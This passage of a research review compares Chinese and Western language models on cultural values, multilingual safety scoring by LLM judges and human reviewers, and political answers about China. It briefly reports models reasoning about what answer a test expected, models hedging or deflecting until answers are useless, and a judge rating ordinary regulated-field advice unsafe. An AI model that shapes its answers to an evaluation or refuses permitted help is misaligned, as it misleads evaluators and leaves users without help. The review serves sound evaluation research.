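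In the remaining scores, the effect of origin is less clear because the models' profiles didn't group neatly by country. Switching to Chinese tended to raise scores on purity, loyalty, authority and social dominance and to lower them on fairness, agreeableness and openness. That looks like a shift towards traditional values, but moral disengagement, the habit of excusing one's own bad conduct, also fell. GPT-5.4's scores changed least between languages. Shao and colleagues call their findings about origin exploratory because each group contains few models and the companies differ in many other ways.

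### A direct comparison of China and the West

*Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* addresses origin most directly, comparing more than twenty Chinese and Western models. It uses several tests that measure different things, and many of these tests come from the research team's earlier papers.

In dilemmas between two defensible options, Chinese and American models both tended to put truth above loyalty and the long term above the short term. Across the models, they chose truth 93% of the time and the long term 84%. When a bad consequence was added to the option a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative, the Chinese model Qwen2-72B and the American models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B all rarely changed their choices. The models also did not split by country over a series of worsening dilemmas, in which Claude and the Chinese GLM-4-Air kept fairly steady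 priorities while Llama and DeepSeek did not.

Other results concern how well a model imitates people, which is a different ability. In one test, models played American and Chinese survey respondents, and the researchers measured how far their answers were from real ones. Mistral's models did better than Meta's Llama-3 models for both countries, with average distances of 0.93 against 1.28 for the United States and 0.92 against 1.35 for China. Both families are Western, so a single "Western" average would have hidden this difference. The statistical test behind it calls for caution, because its 52 degrees of freedom imply 54 separate scores, far more than the number of models. The study scores every model on nine values, and scores from the same model aren't independent evidence about a model family.

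In another imitation test, GPT-4o and two Chinese models, Doubao and GLM-4-Air, predicted how individual Americans had answered a survey, and whether a Chinese or an American model did best depended on the prompt. When prompted to reason about each respondent's personality, Doubao was right 47% of the time, GPT-4o 38% and GLM-4-Air 34%. With a prompting method from earlier work, GPT-4o came first with 37% and Doubao last with 24%.

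The study nevertheless describes two national paths, with Chinese developers concentrating on multilingual data and Western developers on new designs. Its results on model behaviour support this only weakly. Its main example of the Chinese path is Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, an American model with extra training on Chinese text.

### Why the studies disagree about size

The evidence on which matters more is mixed. Origin makes little difference in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, and Haslett and colleagues likewise found that all twenty of their models answered questionnaires more like Americans. But Shao and colleagues found that origin matters more than language for unanswered items, and Buyl and colleagues found that both affect how models judge political figures. Lu and colleagues found that language clearly shifts GPT's answers, but in *GYROval* it hardly changes the order of the models.

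The studies conflict less than this suggests, because they measure effects in different ways. A shift that all the models share changes their scores but not their ranking, and may or may not bring them closer to people's survey answers. Effect sizes are comparable only when studies use the same outcome on the same scale.

The answer also depends on which models and languages are tested. Adding Swahili to a test in English and Spanish will probably increase the language effect, and replacing one Chinese model can create or remove an origin effect, as happened with the Shenzhen dilemma. A statement such as "language matters twice as much as origin" would describe a particular selection of models, languages and questions.

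### What makes a model Chinese or American?

Shao and colleagues group models by their developer's country, but warn that models in the same group may not share training data, design or safety policy. The country label works well enough for GPT-5.4 or Doubao, but some models were developed partly in one country and partly in another.

The Llama-3-8B family in *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* shows that a model's country label may tell us little about its values. Meta's original model, before its training as an assistant, leaned only slightly towards American survey answers. Meta's assistant version leaned strongly towards them, and the version with extra Chinese training leaned strongly towards Chinese ones. The extra training improved results on Chinese values but hardly improved them on American values. All three started from the same American model,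 so the differences came from later training. The study discusses the version with extra Chinese training as a Chinese model, which is reasonable if origin means the intended users but wrong if it means where most of the training took place.

Models can also inherit behaviour through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, in The Next Web, reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from Reuters, reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models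 have been catching up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

That dispute is about capability, and neither side has shown what distillation did to the models' values. It could have changed them a lot, judging by how much DeepSeek's answers affected Wu and colleagues' copies of Llama. But a company might distil only mathematics and programming, and train its model's manner and opinions on its own data. If answers from American models shaped a Chinese model's values, the two countries' models would look more alike than their developers' choices alone would have made them. A small gap between them would then be weak evidence that national origin has no influence.

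Anthropologists call a version of this difficulty Galton's problem. In the 1880s Edward Tylor collected information on about 350 societies and found that certain marriage customs tended to occur together, which he took as evidence that one custom led to another. Francis Galton objected that many of the societies might have copied the customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. If ten societies took both customs from the same source, Tylor's method would count them as ten pieces of evidence about whether the customs are connected, when they provide only one.

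Copying happens more readily between language models than between societies, because developers share web text, open-weight models and one another's outputs. The two Yandex models that answered identically in *GYROval* are an extreme case.

In Shao and colleagues, the three Chinese models had the three highest rates of unanswered items among the nine models. If the Chinese labels were assigned at random, this would happen once in 84 tries. That figure probably overstates the evidence for an origin effect, because the six American models come from only three companies, and models from one company are likely to share much of their training. With each company counted once, the three Chinese companies have the three highest rates of six, which would happen by chance once in 20 tries. That result is still suggestive, but someone who looked at many comparisons could find a pattern this strong by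 chance.

A simple formula shows how much common ancestry limits the value of a larger sample. Suppose that models depart from what is typical of their country with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that departures within a country correlate at $\rho$ because the models have common ancestors. With $k$ models from each of two countries, the standard error of the difference between the country averages is

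$$\sigma\sqrt{2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 points and $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard error is 11.5 points with three models per country and still 10.5 with ten. If the models were independent, the standard errors would be 8.2 and 4.5. The true correlation is unknown and surely differs between tests, but whenever it is above zero, adding more models related to the same few can reduce the standard error only so far.

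With a single model from each country, statistics can't help at all. In the openness table, the model term $a_m$ combines something about the country with something about the company's particular product:

$$a_m = \alpha_{\text{country}} + u_m$$

DeepSeek-V3's average lead of 0.21 could come entirely from its being Chinese, entirely from DeepSeek's own decisions, or from any mixture of the two. Testing with more questions, runs and languages would make the 0.21 more precise, but it wouldn't show how much comes from each cause. That requires testing other Chinese and American models whose developers made their decisions independently.

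Most buyers don't need to separate the causes of a difference between two models. A hospital choosing between DeepSeek and GPT needs to know how each answers patients in the languages they speak, and it can find out by testing both models in each of those languages. The results would give it little reason to expect similar answers from Kimi or Claude.

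## Can safety behaviour be scored fairly in several languages?

A hospital that tests two assistants in each of its patients' languages must also decide which answers are unsafe. Nearly every country would want a model to refuse to help with a murder, but countries agree on only part of what safety means. Even when the definition is the same, both people and LLM judges can apply it differently from one language to the next.

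### What China and AILuminate count as unsafe

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 safety risks and mainly concerns services that could sway public opinion. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the 12 hazard categories used in the benchmark of the same name from MLCommons, an American non-profit consortium. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation helped develop the benchmark, so it is only roughly Western.

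Both lists include violence, hatred of ethnic groups, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. Elsewhere they differ:

| Subject | Chinese standard | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, inciting separatism and harming the national image are unsafe | No such category |
| Occupation | Discrimination by occupation is unsafe | Demeaning people for their profession is acceptable |
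| Pornography | Promoting it is unsafe | Unsafe, but testers can leave this category out |
| Medical or financial advice | Unsafe in specialised services if it is badly wrong or useless | Unsafe if it has no disclaimer, even if it is correct |
| Suicide, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons | No entries of their own, though broader entries may cover them | One category each |

The same answer can pass one rule on advice and fail another. If a medical chatbot gives only the correct dose of a drug, its answer passes the Chinese rule but fails AILuminate's because it has no disclaimer. If the chatbot gives a badly wrong dose but adds "ask your doctor", its answer fails the Chinese rule and passes AILuminate's.

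The two tests also treat refusals differently. AILuminate only measures harmful content, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The same model would fail the Chinese standard, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

A pass on one test also cannot be converted into a grade on the other, because the two use different scoring methods. The Chinese standard requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades most systems relative to a reference model, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference.

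A fair comparison could use only the harms on both lists, but even those depend on local law. AILuminate's violent crimes category covers "unlawful violence", and its drug crimes category covers the unlawful use of regulated substances. But Ghosh and colleagues say the benchmark treats all countries and languages the same way. These rules conflict when an act is legal in one country and illegal in another. So far the conflict has had limited practical effect, because MLCommons has published results only in English and French and is still developing Chinese and Hindi versions.

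### Ten languages, two models and a judge

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a safety test that government AI institutes ran together in 2025. Singapore led the work, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

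The English set had 699 prompts in five harm categories. Jailbreaking (attempts to make a model drop its rules) had 251 prompts, privacy had 148, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Of the 448 prompts outside jailbreaking, 400 came from AILuminate. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them.

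A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers then labelled the answers in their own languages, and their labels replaced the model's wherever the two differed.

Human labellers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking, especially outside English, and did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

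An average can hide such differences. Overall scores in French and English were only about one point apart, but both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points higher in English on jailbreaking.

The rates are weak evidence about current products, because both models are now old, and no Chinese model was tested. The scoring problems are likely to stay relevant for longer.

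### Why the judge and the reviewers disagreed

The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or lower in the other four languages. An early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers checked them.

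These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the languages. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every language except English where the institutes tested it. The Farsi set had no jailbreaking prompts, so its lower rate doesn't show that the judge understood Farsi better than Japanese. The rates also seem to combine disagreement over whether an answer was acceptable with disagreement over whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed in 97% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but they differed more often over what counted as a refusal.

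The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need, mentioned legal and ethical considerations, and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse testing someone's hair.

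A warning is easy for a judge to look for, and under AILuminate's rules a disclaimer makes medical or legal advice acceptable, but not help with a crime. The institutes' own guidelines were not entirely clear about this. The Cantonese reviewer had to accept an answer with usable details on making fake videos of a public figure because it included a warning, and the reviewer objected to the rule.

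### Local law and local manners

Another request concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* and was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright. The Cantonese reviewers worked in Canada and judged answers by Canadian law. Canadian copyright in the poem expired at the start of 2016, so a model that refused to help was being too cautious. British copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, and Eliot died in 1965, so the same request could still be a violation in Britain.

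This is item bias with a legal cause. A perfect translation would not remove it, because the poem's legal status depends on the user's country rather than on the language of the question. The right answer to the same Cantonese sentence could differ between a user in Hong Kong and one in Toronto, so test designers have to specify where the user is.

The institutes found that models often avoided a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and suggest that this is because people would find it rude. English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones tended to begin with an explanation. The judge usually missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start of the answer, so its scores would have understated how often the models refused in Farsi.

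The judge also missed many refusals in the Japanese test. On the 400 AILuminate prompts, reviewers counted 152 refusals by one model and 224 by the other, while the judge found only 67 and 150. But 62% of the answers in that test were in English, so Japanese politeness is unlikely to explain all of the misses. In Kiswahili, by contrast, the judge counted more refusals than the reviewers did.

Some indirect answers differed in substance as well as politeness. When a prompt raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned it, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The reviewer accepted both under the guidelines but worried that the Farsi answer could reinforce sexist beliefs. A scorer who treated every soft answer as merely polite would miss differences like this.

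### How a judge can create or hide a gap

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers is truly unsafe. The judge misses a share $m$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. It then reports an unsafe rate of

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

The table shows what happens when the judge never flags a safe answer ($f = 0$) but misses more unsafe answers in language Y than in language X.

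| | Truly unsafe | Missed by the judge | Reported as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal safety, language X | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Equal safety, language Y | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Unequal safety, language X | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Unequal safety, language Y | 18% | 50% | 9% |

In the first pair, the model is equally safe in both languages but looks much safer in Y. In the second pair, it is much less safe in Y, but the judge's scores show no difference.

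A miss rate of 50% is realistic. In the Japanese test, reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, and the judge missed 40 of them. It also missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted.

Even if a judge disagrees with reviewers equally often in two languages, its scores may not be comparable either. For example, 20% of a model's answers might be unsafe in both language X and language Y, and the judge might disagree with reviewers on 10% of answers in each. If all its errors in X are misses and all its errors in Y are false alarms, it will report 10% unsafe in X and 30% in Y. Researchers should therefore publish the rates of misses and false alarms separately for each language.

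They can then correct the reported rate by rearranging the formula:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

The correction needs error rates for each model as well as for each language. The judge marked 2.75% of the second Japanese model's answers unacceptable. Correcting this with the first model's miss rate (40 out of 81) gives 5.4%, but the reviewers found 7.5%. The two models' miss rates, 49% and 63%, are based on so few answers that the difference could be chance, which is another reason to label a larger sample.

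### Answers that make no sense

A model that can't write a language well may also fail to write anything harmful in it. Some Telugu answers were so hard to read that reviewers could mark them as safe, and many "harmless" ones had nothing to do with the question. Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in an early test with images, where some open systems were "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A later version of the same model with better Telugu might become more dangerous even if its tendency to help stayed the same.

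How invalid answers are counted can matter more than any other scoring choice. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B in ten languages and labels invalid answers separately. In Swahili, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, labelled 88 answers safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The model's safe rate was therefore 59% if invalid answers count as safe, 41% if they are left out, and 28% if they count as failures. In English, no answers were invalid and the safe rate was 97%.

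The study compared its judge, GPT-4o, with human reviewers on 300 answers. The reviewers labelled 164 safe and 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o labelled 150 of each. The study calls this close agreement, but similar totals can hide many disagreements that cancel out. The figures show only that GPT-4o and the reviewers disagreed on at least 14 answers.

In the joint exercise, models also often replied in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Its score still helps predict what a Telugu speaker would see, but it is weak evidence of how safe the model's Telugu writing is. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label for some such cases and recommend separate labels for nonsense, irrelevant answers and mixed languages.

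### Do human reviewers agree?

The calculation treats the human verdict as the truth, but human verdicts are not always reliable. Four Korean reviewers disagreed substantially on several answers, and sometimes one of them changed their mind on a second reading. When a French and an English reviewer read similar answers to a question about disabling copyright protection, only the French reviewer thought theirs gave enough detail for someone to act on.

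Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages to what the models wrote, and the rest to the reviewers. That is reassuring about the general pattern, but a slightly stricter reviewer could alone produce a gap of one or two points. Farsi and Telugu each had only one reviewer, so nobody can separate that person's strictness from the safety of the answers.

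The Japanese reviewers could also see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided. This may have pulled their labels towards the judge's and made the judge look more accurate than it was. Hiding both would be an easy improvement. The Korean reviewers suggest replacing yes/no labels with several grades. This would help with borderline answers, but reviewers in different countries would still need shared examples of each grade.

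### Newer tests of the judges

In the joint exercise, both the answers and the judge's errors could change with the language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers the same across languages by translating them. GPT-4o-mini answered 356 English prompts, and Google Translate put the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then scored every version on six yes/no questions, including whether the answer was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it was culturally sensitive.

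Most of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned more obvious harms, such as violence. To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often the judges disagreed and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance, given how common each verdict was. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

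The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether the English advice was safe. They called most answers safe, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Alpha was therefore −0.04, and it was also slightly below zero in the other five languages. On the violence prompts, alpha for safety was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu, although raw agreement was less than two percentage points lower in Telugu. Alpha for refusals to those prompts was about 0.9 in every language, while alpha for cultural sensitivity was close to zero.

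Some of the disagreement between judges is about what counts as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted the advice. Averaging their verdicts would not settle which judge is right, and replacing one judge with another could change a model's rating from safe to unsafe even if its answers stayed the same.

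Other inconsistencies look more like errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe without that warning. Nobody thoroughly checked the translations, so some changes of verdict may be reasonable responses to a bad translation. None of the six judges came from a Chinese company, so it is unclear whether models from Chinese companies would judge safety differently.

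Broader tests also suggest caution. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites work by Fu and Liu in which five judges scored answers in 25 languages. Their average agreement was about 0.3 on a similar chance-corrected scale, and it was lower in languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that studies often don't check the judge in each language. One study of Arabic, for example, relied on an English benchmark in which GPT-4 agreed with people about 85% of the time.

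*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports better results. It compared a judge with people on 1,280 answers from models that read both images and text, and they agreed more than 92% of the time on average across ten languages. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable if the sample contained many unsafe answers. However, fewer than 16% of attacks succeeded in the study's comparison of two safety methods. If unsafe answers were equally rare in the sample, a judge that called everything safe would have agreed with people more than 84% of the time.

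## What do tests of political answers by Chinese and American models show?

American officials use tests of political answers to argue against relying on Chinese models, so these tests probably have more practical effect than any values questionnaire. In all of these tests, Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's positions more often than American models do. The size of the difference is less clear, and so is whether each repetition is a fault.

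### Errors, omissions and contested judgments

A political answer can have three kinds of fault, and a scorer needs something different to identify each:

| Fault | Example | What a scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A model denies that soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in June 1989 | Evidence of what happened |
| Omission | Asked what happened there that month, a model describes only the square | A question that asks for the missing fact |
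| Contested judgment | A model states that Taiwan belongs to China | A political standard |

Omissions are easy to score only when the question is direct. The research group China Media Project asked DeepSeek R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. A reply about national solidarity could be entirely true and still leave out the number. If the group had asked only for a summary of the earthquake, reasonable scorers could disagree about whether the summary had to mention the schools.

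*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) grades a contested judgment as pass or fail. All six Chinese models failed its test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both English and Chinese. Those zeros show that the two models consistently side with Beijing on Taiwan, but a scorer who accepted Beijing's position could give many of the same answers full marks.

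The Decoder reports that the company NewsGuard tested Chinese models on ten verifiably false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media. The models answered wrongly or evasively 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin, but these rates don't separate wrong answers from evasive ones. The list of claims is also one-sided, since a model could repeat false claims from the American press without losing points.

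A study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* measured refusals and inaccurate answers separately, using 145 politically sensitive questions and nine models. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate reached 22%, while no Western model's exceeded 10%. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, gives the refusal rates as 30–60% for the Chinese models and 0–3% for the Western ones. Comparing the models requires both rates, because a model that refuses a question can't give an inaccurate answer to it.

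An answer can also promote the official line without containing an error. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers that four models gave to sensitive questions. The reviewers found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's, but factual errors in only 34% of DeepSeek's. So at least 44% of DeepSeek's answers had the framing and no error. Deciding what counts as propaganda framing again requires a political standard, although the reviewers could often have agreed on whose phrases a model was using.

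### The US government's score

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its first results from testing models' answers to political questions in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the political part as 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

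NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were low, and in English the gap was only two or three percentage points. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

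CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and in December 2025 CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score" of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The score was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. It is the average percentage of listed Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. If question $q$ has $n_q$ talking points and the model agrees with $a_q$ of them, the score over $Q$ questions is

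$$S = \frac{100}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{a_q}{n_q}$$

Kimi's score of 26% could mean that it agrees with about a quarter of the talking points on every question, or with all of them on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. Using the model would be very different in these two cases. We also can't compare Kimi's score with DeepSeek V3.1's 12%, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two tests.

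The score has some construct bias because CAISI presents it as a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement with a government's talking points. By the published definition, a model that refused every question would score zero, so the most censored model could appear to be the least censored. A model can also score higher by stating a talking point that is true, which isn't censorship.

More importantly, CAISI has no comparable list of official American positions, such as Washington's reasons for restricting chip exports. GPT-5's low score therefore shows that it rarely repeats Beijing's positions, but not that it is neutral between governments.

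CAISI avoided one source of method bias by running the downloaded DeepSeek models itself, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app. The result is therefore more useful to a company that hosts the model than to someone who uses the app. Item bias is harder to rule out because a Chinese developer may have trained its model to give a fixed answer about Taiwan.

These figures are also old. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only on capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capability, security and safeguards. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 only on cyberattacks. We have to rely on other sources for the political answers of current models.

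### How "pro-China lean" changes with the test

The most recent broad comparison is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI. It tested Chinese, American and other models with hundreds of free-response questions in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Some questions were factual, and others asked for opinions or judgments about what ought to happen.

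Ozerov counts an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Ozerov deserves credit for stating this standard openly, but it mixes sympathy for China with support for government authority in general. A model whose answers support every government's power to limit protests would count as pro-China, even if those answers didn't favor China over other countries.

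Ozerov found that the score depended heavily on how the test was run:

- **Language.** Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger for the Chinese models.
- **Deployment country.** Some models became more favourable when told that they were working inside a company in mainland China instead of one in the United States.
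- **Answer format.** Forcing a yes or no changed some results substantially. Models also reasoned much more often about what answer the test expected.
- **Agent software.** Chinese models usually showed less lean, and refused less, inside software that lets them work as coding agents.

The effect of the deployment country fits the earlier evidence that models treat language partly as a clue about the user. Because agent software also affects the results, a company that uses a Chinese model to write code can't assume that the model will behave as it did in a chat-window test.

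Some of these effects may not appear in finished products. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. A chatbot's filters and instructions might impose the same political line in every language, even if the underlying model's answers differ between languages.

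The results don't divide neatly by country either. Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation. Some American models occasionally repeated Party narratives. In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An average over hundreds of questions can hide that a model follows the official line on Taiwan but not on other topics.

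### What should a refusal count as?

Vals AI's scale runs from −1 to +1, and mixed answers always score 0. Readers can choose whether a refusal scores 0, scores +1 or drops out of the average. Suppose that critical answers score −1 and pro-China ones +1, and that two models answer as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-China | 20% | 40% |
| Critical | 30% | 35% |
| Mixed | 10% | 25% |
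| Refused | 40% | 0% |
| Score if refusals count as 0 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Score if refusals drop out | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| Score if refusals count as +1 | +0.30 | +0.05 |

Model A is less pro-China than the other model under the first two rules but far more pro-China under the third. The choice of rule matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which often refuses to answer on political topics. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and more often endorse the official position.

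Counting refusals as +1 assumes that refusing to answer serves the Chinese government. That is plausible for a question about Tiananmen, but a model might refuse because its developer wants it to avoid all politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a prompt to see whether the model answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) keeps the request the same and changes only whether it concerns China, another country or an invented one. If a model will help to organise a petition in an invented country but not in China, the danger of petitions in general can't explain the refusal.

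Refusals are also hard to recognise. In that study, models answering in Chinese often sent the user to official channels or hedged until the answer was useless, without refusing outright. Such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore understate how much less the models help in Chinese, a similar error to that of the judge that missed polite refusals in Farsi.

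### Answers about other countries

In April 2026, CEIAS tested whether political training affects Chinese models' answers about subjects other than China. It asked four models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of the opposition, and analysed Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then described China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

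Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced the country in the question. A score of 2 or more meant that China had substantially taken over. These are the rates on the ten most sensitive topics:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

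The topic of the question triggered the change of subject, whether the country was China's friend or rival. Questions about food, geography and history mostly got normal answers, except when they were about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

This construct is less political than pro-China lean, because people of any politics can see that an answer about China's diplomacy doesn't answer a question about Australia's. But the scale counts only Chinese material, so a model that answered a question about Kenya with the US government's views would have scored 0, the best possible score. CEIAS also tested no American models.

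When CEIAS asked in English about each country's policy towards Taiwan, Qwen failed 86% of the time. That question alone accounts for about 8.6 of Qwen's 14 percentage points across the ten topics, so Qwen shows little of Kimi's general tendency.

Several features of the CEIAS test could have introduced method bias. CEIAS translated the questions automatically, asked each one once and did not have a blinded human panel check the scores. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS suspects that Chinese regulation causes the effect, since developers must prove that their models can recognise sensitive topics. Regulation may be part of the explanation, but Qwen and GLM come from companies under the same rules and rarely changed the subject in English.

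### State media in the training data

Regulation of developers can't explain why American models also give more favorable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese. In their *Nature* article *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on six studies to argue that part of the cause is text that governments have placed on the web.

Waight and colleagues first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared its text with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They found long runs of matching words in 3.1 million Chinese documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political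 leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. When given the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, the models completed 3–10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

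In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, and general Chinese web text had the weakest. The original model said that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

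This shows that such text can change a model's political answers, but not how much it changed those of GPT or Claude. The researchers' article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, warns that the most recent training documents have an outsized influence. Commercial models are trained on the same articles mixed with much more text from other sources, and later training may counteract the articles' effect.

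The fourth study therefore asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, so the model wasn't more positive about everything in Chinese. With language models as judges, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Party.

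These percentages show how often one answer is more favourable than the other, not by how much. If every Chinese answer were only slightly more favourable than its English counterpart, the figure would be 100%. The English answers aren't a neutral baseline either, since the English-language press has its own view of China.

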